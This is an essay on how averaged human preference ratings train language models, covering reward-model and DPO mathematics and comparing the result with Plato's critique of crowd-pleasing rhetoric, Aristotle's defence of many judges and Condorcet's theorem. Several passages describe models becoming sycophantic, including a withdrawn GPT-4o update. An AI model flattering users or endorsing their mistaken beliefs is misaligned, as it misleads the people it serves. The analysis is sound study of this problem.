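# Training language models on averaged human preference ratings: crowd appeal, accuracy and the classical critique of rhetoric

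## How many people's ratings become one training signal

A large language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A model trained only to do this makes a poor assistant because it may ignore instructions or make up facts, so developers train it further. One of the main ways is to show people two or more of the model's answers, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the ones they choose. These people, called raters, may be paid workers, subject experts or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Such methods are called preference training, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

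Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, the company's text predictor at the time, and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the user supplied all the facts, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

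The answer most people prefer may not be accurate or good for the person who asked. Plato raised this concern about the orators of Athens, who he thought had learned what crowds enjoy hearing. Examining the same concern in language models requires knowing what happens to a rating after someone gives it.

### From choices to a score

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A praises the letter and suggests two small edits. Answer B points out that the letter never mentions the experience the job advertisement asks for. A hundred raters read both, and seventy choose A.

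The developer's next step is to fit a reward model: a second model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers have to account for the raters' choices, and for that the developer needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

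$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Fitting means finding the scores that make the actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair with a 70–30 split, that happens when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.7$, so the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because only the gap matters. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged zero.

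Two different panels can produce the same fitted gap of 0.85. All hundred raters may lean mildly towards A, each picking it seven times in ten, or seventy may firmly want the encouragement in A while thirty firmly want the criticism in B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared opinion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as the taste of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices at once. Halpern and colleagues also report that many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting, which would drop the votes of the thirty raters who wanted B from the data.

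Real projects collect only a sample of the possible ratings. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs. The reward model has to extrapolate from such a sample to unrated answers and new questions. Halpern and colleagues stress that it also has to extrapolate from the raters to a much wider public.

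It is hard to tell from the InstructGPT figures how well that last step works. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (Two people drawn at random from the cover-letter panel would agree 58% of the time, so that pair of letters is more contested than the average pair.) Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. That is a small loss, but all of these people had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and they did not claim that it captures human values in general.

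### From a score to behaviour

In the next stage the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. With nothing to hold it back, the model would settle on whichever answer scores highest and repeat it. It could also drift into text unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's numbers mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model's distribution of answers before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give both reasons for it: the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

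$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ an answer. The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become, so it is zero if nothing has changed. β is the optimisation pressure. A large β reduces the penalty and lets training move the model a long way to increase the reward.

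This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Take each answer's base probability, multiply it by exp(β × reward), and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. With only two answers the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let the base policy give A with probability $q$, the trained policy with probability $p$, and call the score gap $d$. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is

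$$p\,d - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right],$$

and its slope is zero when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\beta d}.$$

So training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{\beta d}$. For the cover letter, $e^{0.85}$ is about 7/3, the ratio of the raters' votes, so the odds grow by a factor of $(7/3)^\beta$. The table shows the result for a base policy that gives A and B equally often, and for two variations.

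| β | 70% of raters prefer A, even base policy | 55% prefer A, even base policy | 70% prefer A, base policy gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 21% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 88% | 99.8% |

At β = 1 and from an even start, the model reproduces the split among the raters. At β = 5 it gives answer A 98.6% of the time, so users who agree with the thirty raters in the minority almost never see the answer they prefer. Training has turned a majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour, although nobody in the process decided that the minority was wrong. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a flaw in the reward model too small to notice can become large once training optimises against that model.

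Developers often want this concentration, though. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They write that a good model should know about the misconception but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, if A is correct and B is false, a model that gives B 30% of the time is a bad model. The calculation is the same whether the 30% of raters who prefer B are mistaken or want something different.

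The formula depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The formula also describes an ideal end point. Shapira and colleagues note that the training algorithms in use approximate it when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Real reward models also learn from a limited number of comparisons. The 98.6% figure therefore indicates the direction and rough size of the effect, but it does not predict the behavior of any particular product.

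Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same end point without a separate reward model. They turned the solution around: if the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy, up to the unknown total $Z(x)$. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same question, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a quantity one can compute from the language model itself, and training consists of minimising, over all rated pairs with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$,

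$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Rafailov and colleagues write β for the reciprocal, which is the weight on the penalty. Each step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. On the cover-letter votes with β = 5, the loss is again lowest when the model gives answer A a probability of 98.6%. Gölz and colleagues therefore treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent. DPO is simpler to run, but it still trains the model on whatever preferences the ratings contain.

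Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and selects among its answers when a user asks. The system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If the base policy is equally likely to produce A and B, the user with the cover letter receives B only if every draw is B. The probability of receiving A is therefore 1 − 0.5^N, which is 75% with two draws and 98.4% with six. Only the order of the scores matters, so a 51% majority would produce the same 98.4% as a 70% one, provided the reward model ranked the answers correctly. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N also amounts to reweighting the base policy towards high-scoring answers, with N in the role of β. Researchers usually calculate its distance from the base policy as ln N − (N−1)/N, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on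 the best-of-n alignment policy*, found that this formula can be very inaccurate. For two equally likely answers, the true distance never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

### What a rating might measure

This mathematics uses only a record of which answer won, not the raters' reasons for choosing it. One rater may have chosen A for the cover letter because it was more pleasant to read. Another may have believed what it said because the letter looked fine to them. A third may have judged that encouragement plus two quick edits was more likely to get the writer an interview. For many questions, the answer that pleases the rater is also the one the rater believes to be true and the one that would serve the user. When these differ, the reward model learns a blend of the three criteria in proportions that nobody has measured.

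The effect of belief is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose 60% of raters hold a misconception and every rater picks the answer that matches their own belief. From an even base policy and at β = 5, the trained model asserts the misconception 88% of the time, even though no rater flattered anyone or was careless. If 60% of the same raters had been right about a different question, the model would have become more accurate than they are.

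Developers try to steer raters with instructions, but these have varied in what they prioritise and how much they specify. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. Where these conflicted, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what the researchers really cared about. In a 2022 paper, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a looser practice in which they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, criticise this as an abdication, because somebody has to define acceptable behaviour and the developer had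 left that to the raters. One defence of the practice is that it at least collects the raters' own opinions rather than their interpretation of a rulebook.

It also matters who is judging. Paid raters did not write the question, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that raters may misjudge what the user wanted. A thumbs-up from the user avoids that problem, because users know their own purpose. But users press the button minutes after asking, and someone who asked for a cover letter will not hear from the employer for weeks. They may also be unable to tell that the letter lacks an essential paragraph, since someone who could tell might not have needed help.

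### Which signals developers use now

Developers now supplement human ratings with other signals, including votes from AI graders, which are language models that score answers in place of human raters, usually by written rules. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues explain that the grader receives instructions, perhaps a few examples, and two candidate texts, and its completion of a line such as "Preferred Summary=" counts as the vote. They cite an estimate that such votes cost a tenth as much as human ones. Developers can then train a reward model on these votes as they would on human votes. People still write the rules and decide what to do when they conflict, which Halpern and colleagues count as another case of merging many opinions into one.

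The training signal can also come from an automatic check. A program can run code against tests or verify a mathematical proof line by line, without anyone judging which answer is better. Shapira and colleagues treat these as cases where the reward tracks correctness directly. Automatic checks only work for questions with checkable answers, so they can't be used for the cover letter. For advice, explanation and most conversation, the reward still has to come from a person's judgement or a model's imitation of it.

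The most informative public account of a mix of reward signals comes from two OpenAI posts about a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic (too ready to endorse whatever the user believed). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what OpenAI's reward signals try to capture, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", but it does not identify that signal or give the weights of the others. The earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a way to teach models to apply OpenAI's principles.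 User opinion also influenced the decision to release the update. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Partly because these results were good, it released the update despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

Less information is available for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have filed the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, Anthropic includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training corpus but does not specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. Anthropic also states there that chats may enter training if a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise gives permission. Its system card for Claude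 Opus 5, the technical report accompanying the model, lists crowd workers under model training, so paid people evidently still play some part in it. Written principles also matter. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says that this stage of training for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to produce behaviour in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) covers its current flagship model. According to the summary, OpenAI may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to their privacy settings, and it worked with vendors and experienced professionals to create data for particular tasks. The summary does not mention preference ratings, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the EU's form for such summaries has headings for web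 pages, licensed material, user data and synthetic data but none for ratings. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its improvements in alignment, which at least confirms that grading still shapes the model's behaviour.

At these two companies, then, preference data and user feedback were still available for training in 2025 and 2026, alongside written principles and other rewards. The three fuller documents, OpenAI's longer 2025 post and the two EU summaries, do not state how much weight any of these signals has. An experiment on a model that learned from human ratings alone is therefore evidence about one part of a current assistant's training, and the weight of that part is unknown.

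### Four views of the result

A view that goes back to Plato holds that training a model to win approval teaches it flattery, because the score measures only approval. Those who trust the crowd reply that many ordinary judges, who each know a little and make different mistakes, are reliable as a group, so turning 70% into 98.6% mostly removes noise. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, object to the averaging because it fits one score to people who want different things. Others object that raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward the convincing one, and that adding more such raters does not help.

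## Plato's case against speaking to please a crowd, applied to language models

The charge that rewarding speakers with approval teaches them to flatter goes back to the *Gorgias*, a dialogue Plato wrote in about 385 BC, some years after an Athenian jury condemned his teacher Socrates to death. Socrates questions three men who admire rhetoric, the skill of persuading people by speeches. Gorgias teaches it for a living, Polus is his pupil, and Callicles is an ambitious Athenian. Rhetoric was useful in Athens because public business and trials were settled by speeches to large gatherings of citizens. Plato never argues in his own voice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) cautions that the views he gives Socrates may not be his own, though this doesn't affect the merit of the arguments.

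### The orator, the cook and the doctor

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that Athens built its harbours and walls on the advice of politicians, not craftsmen. He says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed to. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get the job.

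In Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates argues that an orator persuades a crowd without teaching it anything. The crowd must be people who do not know the subject, since the orator would not be more persuasive than a doctor in front of other doctors. The orator does not know medicine either. So when the crowd believes the orator over the doctor, someone who does not know medicine has persuaded others who do not know it, against someone who does. The same is true of every other subject. The orator does not need to know it, only to have some device for appearing to know more than the experts. Gorgias treats this as an advantage, asking whether it isn't a great convenience to learn one art and be a match for every professional.

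This first argument shows that winning over an ignorant crowd is no evidence of knowledge. It does not show that orators say false things, and Gorgias's patients were presumably right to take their medicine. The whole argument depends on the premise that the crowd is ignorant, which Gorgias grants without objection.

With Polus, Socrates goes further and denies that rhetoric is an art. A body can seem to be in good condition when it isn't, and often only a doctor or a trainer can tell. He thinks the same is true of the soul. Doctors look after the body's real condition, while cooks imitate them by pretending to know which foods are best. Socrates says that rhetoric is to justice what cookery is to medicine, and he calls all such imitations "flattery".

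Socrates objects that flattery aims at the pleasant and ignores the best, and that its practitioners cannot explain what they supply or why it works. Because of the second objection, he calls flattery a knack ("habitude" in Lamb's English) rather than an art. He later says that a cook relies on "merely preserving a memory of what is wont to result". He also imagines the body judging food for itself, only by the pleasure it felt, and says that nobody could then tell healthy dishes from tasty ones.

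Near the end of the dialogue, Callicles advises Socrates to give the Athenians what they want. Socrates answers that his speeches aim at what is best, so if anyone ever prosecutes him, he will be like a doctor accused by a cook before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while he himself gave them all kinds of treats. If the doctor truthfully replied that he did it for their health, the children would howl. He loses despite his honesty and knowledge of medicine because the children judge his explanation the same way they judge his treatment, by whether it pleases them.

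Polus answers that nearly everyone agrees with him and hardly anyone with Socrates. Plato has Socrates compare this to the law courts, where one side calls many respectable witnesses and thinks it has refuted the other. Socrates calls this worthless for getting at the truth, since a person can lose to any number of false witnesses. The only witness he wants is the person he is talking to. He recalls that people once laughed at him when he had to put a question to a vote in the city's council and did not know how.

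The one witness Socrates wants can be anybody, so his argument does not express contempt for ordinary people. The witness's agreement carries weight because, unlike someone who has only voted, the witness has first answered questions and faced objections. Later in Plato's dialogue, Socrates tells Callicles that a person needs three things to test another's soul: knowledge, goodwill and frankness. Some people lack knowledge, he says, and others are wise but do not care about Socrates enough to tell him the truth. Gorgias and Polus are wise and friendly but too bashful to be frank. (He credits Callicles with all three, probably with some irony.) Requiring all three of a rater would be stricter than requiring expertise.

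### The keeper of the beast, and what a real art of speaking would need

In the *Republic* Plato puts more of the blame on the audience. People accused the sophists, the paid teachers of the day, of corrupting the young. Socrates replies that the public itself is the biggest sophist. In assemblies, courts and theatres, the crowd shouts its praise and blame so loudly that no private teaching can withstand it. The paid teachers only collect the crowd's opinions and call them wisdom.

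Plato compares such a teacher to the keeper of a large and powerful animal. By living with it, the keeper learns what makes it savage or gentle, what its noises mean and which sounds calm it. He then organizes all this into a system and teaches the system to others. He calls whatever pleases the animal good and whatever annoys it bad, and he cannot explain either word in any other way. He can predict the animal very well, but he mistakes his knowledge of what it likes for knowledge of what is good. Plato also warns that anyone who offers work to the public, whether poetry or politics, and gives the crowd more authority over it than necessary will end up having to supply whatever the crowd likes.

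Plato is more hopeful about rhetoric in the *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), where Socrates asks what it would need in order to be a real art. Phaedrus has heard that an orator need not know what is just, only what will seem just to the people judging. Socrates tests this by supposing that he wants Phaedrus to buy a horse for the war. Neither of them knows what a horse is, but Socrates knows that Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then compose an excellent speech in praise of the donkey that matched everything Phaedrus believed, and Phaedrus would ride a donkey into battle.

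Socrates then imagines a defender of rhetoric replying that nobody forces students to learn speaking before they learn the truth, but that people who know the truth still cannot persuade anyone without rhetoric. He will accept this only if rhetoric turns out to be a genuine art, which requires the speaker to know the subject and to know the soul as a doctor knows the body. In Plato's procedure, the speaker first determines whether the soul is simple or has several forms. If it has several, the speaker counts them and finds out how each one acts and what acts on it. Only then can the speaker fit the right speech to the right listener and do the listener good. Socrates compares anything less to a blind man feeling his way.

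### Sophists in the machine

Several writers have compared language models to the sophists. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasts ChatGPT with the Socrates of the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial. Socrates concludes that he is wiser than other people only because he knows how little he knows, whereas ChatGPT, in her view, states guesses as confidently as facts. She borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth, and calls the sophists the bullshitters of their time. She argues that models are persuasive by design because they have learned the patterns of a great deal of text and RLHF then trains them to satisfy people's preferences. She adds that people often like a good story better than the truth.

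Only the second of these reasons concerns ratings, and Véliz supports it with the spread of fake news rather than any measurement of a model. It is also incomplete, because a person can like an answer without being persuaded by it. Some of her description is now out of date. The ChatGPT she wrote about could not search the web and, she says, never admitted that it did not know something. Current assistants can search the web and admit when they don't know something, though not reliably.

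Melvin Hall's *Plato, Rhetorical Art, ChatGPT, and The Sophist in the Machine* (2023), written for a university writing centre, draws directly on the *Gorgias*. Hall argues that writers put their thoughts in order by choosing words, so people who let ChatGPT choose for them lose that benefit. He calls the system a sophist because it lets users feel that they made the choices and tells them what they want to hear. He does not explain why a program that predicts text would do this. Training on human ratings could explain it, and Plato's argument applies most closely to that training.

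### Plato's characters in preference training

Plato's keeper of the beast is the best match for a reward model. The model can predict people's choices fairly well, and the developer then treats a high score as a sign of a good answer. But the keeper calls "good" whatever pleases the beast, and the model's score likewise reflects only what people choose. If people chose a healthy dish and a tasty dish equally often, both would get the same score.

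The language model takes the orator's place in Plato's argument. Under RLHF it learns by trial and error, which Plato might have said is how a cook learns. A defender of the models could answer that a cook cannot explain why a dish is healthy, whereas a current model can explain its advice at length. That is true, and the explanation has some value when it can be checked. But when raters score the explanation along with the advice, the same training shapes both, and the model is in the position of Plato's doctor, who has to defend himself before a jury of children. Fluency alone does not make its explanation the kind of account Socrates wanted.

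The trial has a rough parallel in the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where users' clicks helped outweigh the doubts of some of OpenAI's own testers. But the testers had only an uneasy feeling, not knowledge like the doctor's knowledge of medicine. OpenAI also reversed its decision, unlike the Athenians.

It is harder to say who the jury is in preference training. Plato complained that the judges do not know the subject and that they enjoy the treats. The children in his story have both failings, but a rater may have only one. In the cover letter example, a paid rater gets no pleasure from hearing a stranger's letter praised. If that rater picks the praise, the reason is more likely ignorance, since the letter looks fine to someone who does not hire people. The applicant who presses thumbs-up is much more like the child, even with years of experience in hiring, because experts also like to hear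 that their work is good.

Plato's charge of flattery applies mainly to users' feedback on their own conversations, while his earlier argument about the orator and the doctor applies mainly to paid ratings. These problems need different remedies, since hiring experts as raters would help with ignorance but do little about flattery in users' thumbs-up ratings. Flattery can also enter paid ratings, even when the rater is not the one being flattered. For example, a conscientious rater who imagines a nervous applicant might choose the praise on the applicant's behalf.

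### Where the comparison strains

A language model answers one person at a time, while an orator addresses thousands. The difference matters because Socrates, according to Dow (2024), *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, rejected all persuasion of crowds in assemblies and courts, however well-meaning the speaker. Dow argues that Socrates uses "true politics" to mean his own habit of philosophical conversation with a few people at a time. A chat with a language model looks rather like that, since the user can interrupt, ask for reasons and take as long as they like.

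Dow also explains that crowds were a problem because the people in them lacked knowledge and the occasion left no time to teach them. Socrates could in principle have accepted a speech to a large crowd of experts. A user's conversation with a model may well avoid both problems. The rating session, where the model acquires the habits it brings to that conversation, often does not, since a rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject has no time to learn the subject first.

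Privacy does not by itself protect a user from rhetoric. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that rhetoric leads souls through speech in private as well as in public, which would include a chat with a model. An assembly usually heard a speaker on the other side, but a user hears only one view unless they ask for another. In private conversation, Socrates differs from a flatterer because he contradicts people. Experiments can measure how often a model contradicts users who are wrong.

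The second strain concerns knowledge. Gorgias's orator knows no medicine, but a model that has learned from medical textbooks and journals may well contain the right answer. Véliz would dispute this, since she thinks such systems do not track the truth at all. Her view was easier to defend when models were trained only on text and ratings than it is now that developers also reward answers that pass automatic checks. If the model does contain the right answer, Plato's worry still applies in a different form, because training for approval would be like teaching a doctor to pander as a cook does. Plato has no such character, since his cook is ignorant and his doctor refuses to pander. A doctor who prescribes sweets is in one way worse than a cook who does, because the patient has better reason to trust him. But the case is also more hopeful, because different training, or even a different instruction,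 might get the model to give the right answer, which a cook never knew.

An orator adjusts to the faces in front of him. A language model can also respond to what a user types, but its readiness to please comes from ratings that other people gave earlier, about other conversations. A user who would welcome harsh criticism therefore gets whatever tone those people favoured. The *Phaedrus* is a better guide to this problem than the *Gorgias*, because in it Socrates wanted the speaker to ask whether the soul has one form or many. Developers who train a model on a single reward score in effect assume that it has one. But the delay also lets developers examine the crowd's verdict before acting on it, which no Athenian orator could do. They can throw out part of it, choose different judges or add another signal, and so decide how much authority to give the crowd, which Plato warned should be no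 more than necessary.

The most serious difficulty with the comparison with medicine is that it assumes there is an expert, like the doctor, who knows better. A doctor knows the right dose of a drug, and a patient who prefers the wrong one is mistaken. But a birthday poem has no equivalent expert, because pleasing the reader is most of the point. Many questions lie in between, such as whether to leave a job or how to word an apology. Plato believed that someone could be an expert in what is good for the soul. Many people would deny this, and Aristotle thought that many ordinary people judging together could do better than a few experts. Plato's argument is strongest where a later event can show that the judges were wrong, such as a job applicant getting no interview or a patient getting worse. It has little force where no such event is possible.

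### Was Plato fair to rhetoric?

Gorgias defends himself before anyone has attacked him. He argues that if a man learns boxing and then beats up his father, nobody blames the boxing teacher, and that people should treat teachers of rhetoric the same way. Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, finds this argument inadequate and thinks Plato meant it to be. Boxers hardly ever hit their parents, which is probably why nobody blames their teachers, but orators abuse their skill often enough that Gorgias feels he needs a defence. He has also just told prospective students that rhetoric will make the doctor their slave, and Barney compares his disclaimer to the fine print on an overpromoted drug.

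Later defenders of rhetoric, among them Aristotle and the Athenian teacher Isocrates, used a trimmed version of the defence against critics who said that rhetoric does harm. Barney thinks they misread Plato, probably on purpose, because they answered as if he had complained about rhetoric's effects when he had criticised what rhetoric is.

Plato objects to a skill that develops by winning approval and isn't tied to knowledge of what is good for the listener. This objection would apply to a language model even if most of its answers turned out well, so a developer doesn't meet it by replying that its assistant does far more good than harm. The developer would have to point to something in the training that is tied to such knowledge. Written principles, automatic checks and expert raters are all candidates, and how good they are is a factual question.

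Scholars also disagree about what separates Socrates from the people he criticises. In *Plato on the Rhetoric of Philosophers and Sophists*, McCoy argues that the difference is his character, because he loves the truth and cares about the person he is talking to. She denies that any method sets him apart, since he uses plenty of courtroom techniques, tells myths and tries to make opponents feel ashamed. She admits that this difference is hard to see from outside, and several characters in the dialogues take him for another crowd-pleaser or a man out to win.

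McCoy and Dow lead to different verdicts on a well-meaning developer. On Dow's reading, a life of public speaking would be servile and flattering even if Socrates himself lived it, so a developer's good intentions cannot make up for a system's dependence on approval. McCoy's reading gives the most weight to the speaker's aim, which a transcript alone cannot reveal. Whether a language model has aims in her sense is contested. The aims built into its rewards are easier to discuss, and OpenAI's included both correctness and users' approval. Dow's reading seems more useful here because it directs attention to who judges and under what conditions, which outsiders can at least ask about.

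Plato's examples also leave more room for pleasure than his slogans do. Möbus argues in *Socrates on Cookery and Rhetoric* that Socrates had nothing against good food, and recommended that cooks prepare it with skill and that people eat it with care. By the same reasoning, a friendly answer is no worse for being friendly. Socrates also never replies directly to Gorgias's story about his brother's patients. The doctor was right about the medicine, but the patient refused to take it until the orator persuaded him. A model that gives correct advice in a form people will accept does what the orator did for the doctor, and it is hard to see what Plato could object to in that.

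InstructGPT partly supports the same conclusion, since training on people's choices made it more honest than GPT-3, or at least more careful. But it showed this on tasks where anyone could check the answer against the text in front of them. Socrates had already allowed for that case when he got Gorgias to agree that the orator would not win among people who know the subject.

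## The case for trusting many ordinary judges

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle took a kinder view of audiences than his teacher Plato did. He held that people "have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually arrive at the truth, and that true claims are nearly always easier to prove and believe than false ones. If a court reached the wrong verdict, he blamed the speakers on the right side for arguing badly.

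Even a slight preference for true answers among raters would be useful, because preference training magnifies any tendency they have, as it did with the praise for the cover letter.

Aristotle was thinking of debates, though. He wanted speakers to be able to argue either side of a question, so that they would see the facts clearly and could refute an opponent who argued unfairly. A rater also compares two answers, but both usually come from the same model and may share a mistake, and neither is written in response to the other.

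### Suppers, houses and feasts

Aristotle makes a different argument in his *Politics* (*A Treatise on Government* in an older English translation), where he asks whether a city should give supreme power to the many or to the few best citizens. He observes that a public supper to which many people contribute is better than one that a single person pays for. In the same way, each of the many brings a share of virtue and wisdom, and together they resemble one person made up of a multitude. He puts this cautiously, and Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, takes him to mean that at least some multitude makes better political decisions than the few best, which allows that other multitudes may do worse.

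In the same chapter (also available in another translation from the IntraText Library), Aristotle argues that the people who use a product can judge it better than its maker. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. Aristotle thus trusts diners to judge the work of the cook, whom Plato had used as his example of a flatterer.

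This is a good argument for letting users judge an assistant, provided they have used what it gave them. The master of the house knows about the damp because he has spent a winter there, while a rater who reads two answers and picks one is more like a visitor on a first viewing. It is also not always obvious who the user is. If an assistant writes a cover letter, the employer who reads it is the user, but the employer doesn't rate the assistant's answer.

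In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also says that it matters whose affairs the judges are deciding. Members of an assembly decide about their own vital interests, so they can guard against irrelevant appeals without help. Jurors decide other people's affairs, and they listen for their own satisfaction and "surrender themselves to the disputants". Paid raters are in the jurors' position, so by this reasoning users should be the better judges. This partly answers the worry that users' own thumbs-up ratings teach models to flatter. The answer works well for someone who asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper and will have to pay the bill, but less well for someone who asks whether their novel is any good. Aristotle says that self-interest and personal pleasure or pain cloud the judgement of jurors and assembly members alike.

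Aristotle has other reservations about audiences. He expects them to be "untrained thinkers" who cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, and he advises speakers to leave out steps. Ideally, he says, a speaker would rely on the bare facts and try only to avoid annoying the audience. He attributes the influence of style and delivery to "the defects of our hearers", and remarks that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry.

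Because of such weaknesses, Aristotle wanted the laws to settle as much as possible in advance. He argued that a few sensible lawgivers are easier to find than many sensible jurors, and that lawgivers have time to think and are not judging a friend or enemy. Although he defended the judgment of ordinary people, he left judges mainly questions of fact, such as whether something happened. Developers who write principles first and then ask raters to apply them follow a similar plan.

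### Condorcet's arithmetic

The supper is only a comparison, and it does not explain why a crowd should be right more often than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, supplied an explanation in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, his theorem covers a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, that a group makes by majority vote. Suppose each judge is right with probability $p$ and the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number $n$ of judges, the majority is right with probability

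$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one judge. With larger panels, the majority is right even more often.

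| Number of judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* distinguishes two claims that these theorems support: that larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller groups or individuals, and that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Condorcet's theorem yields both, but only for judges who do better than chance. If each judge is right 40% of the time, adding enough judges makes the group almost certain to be wrong.

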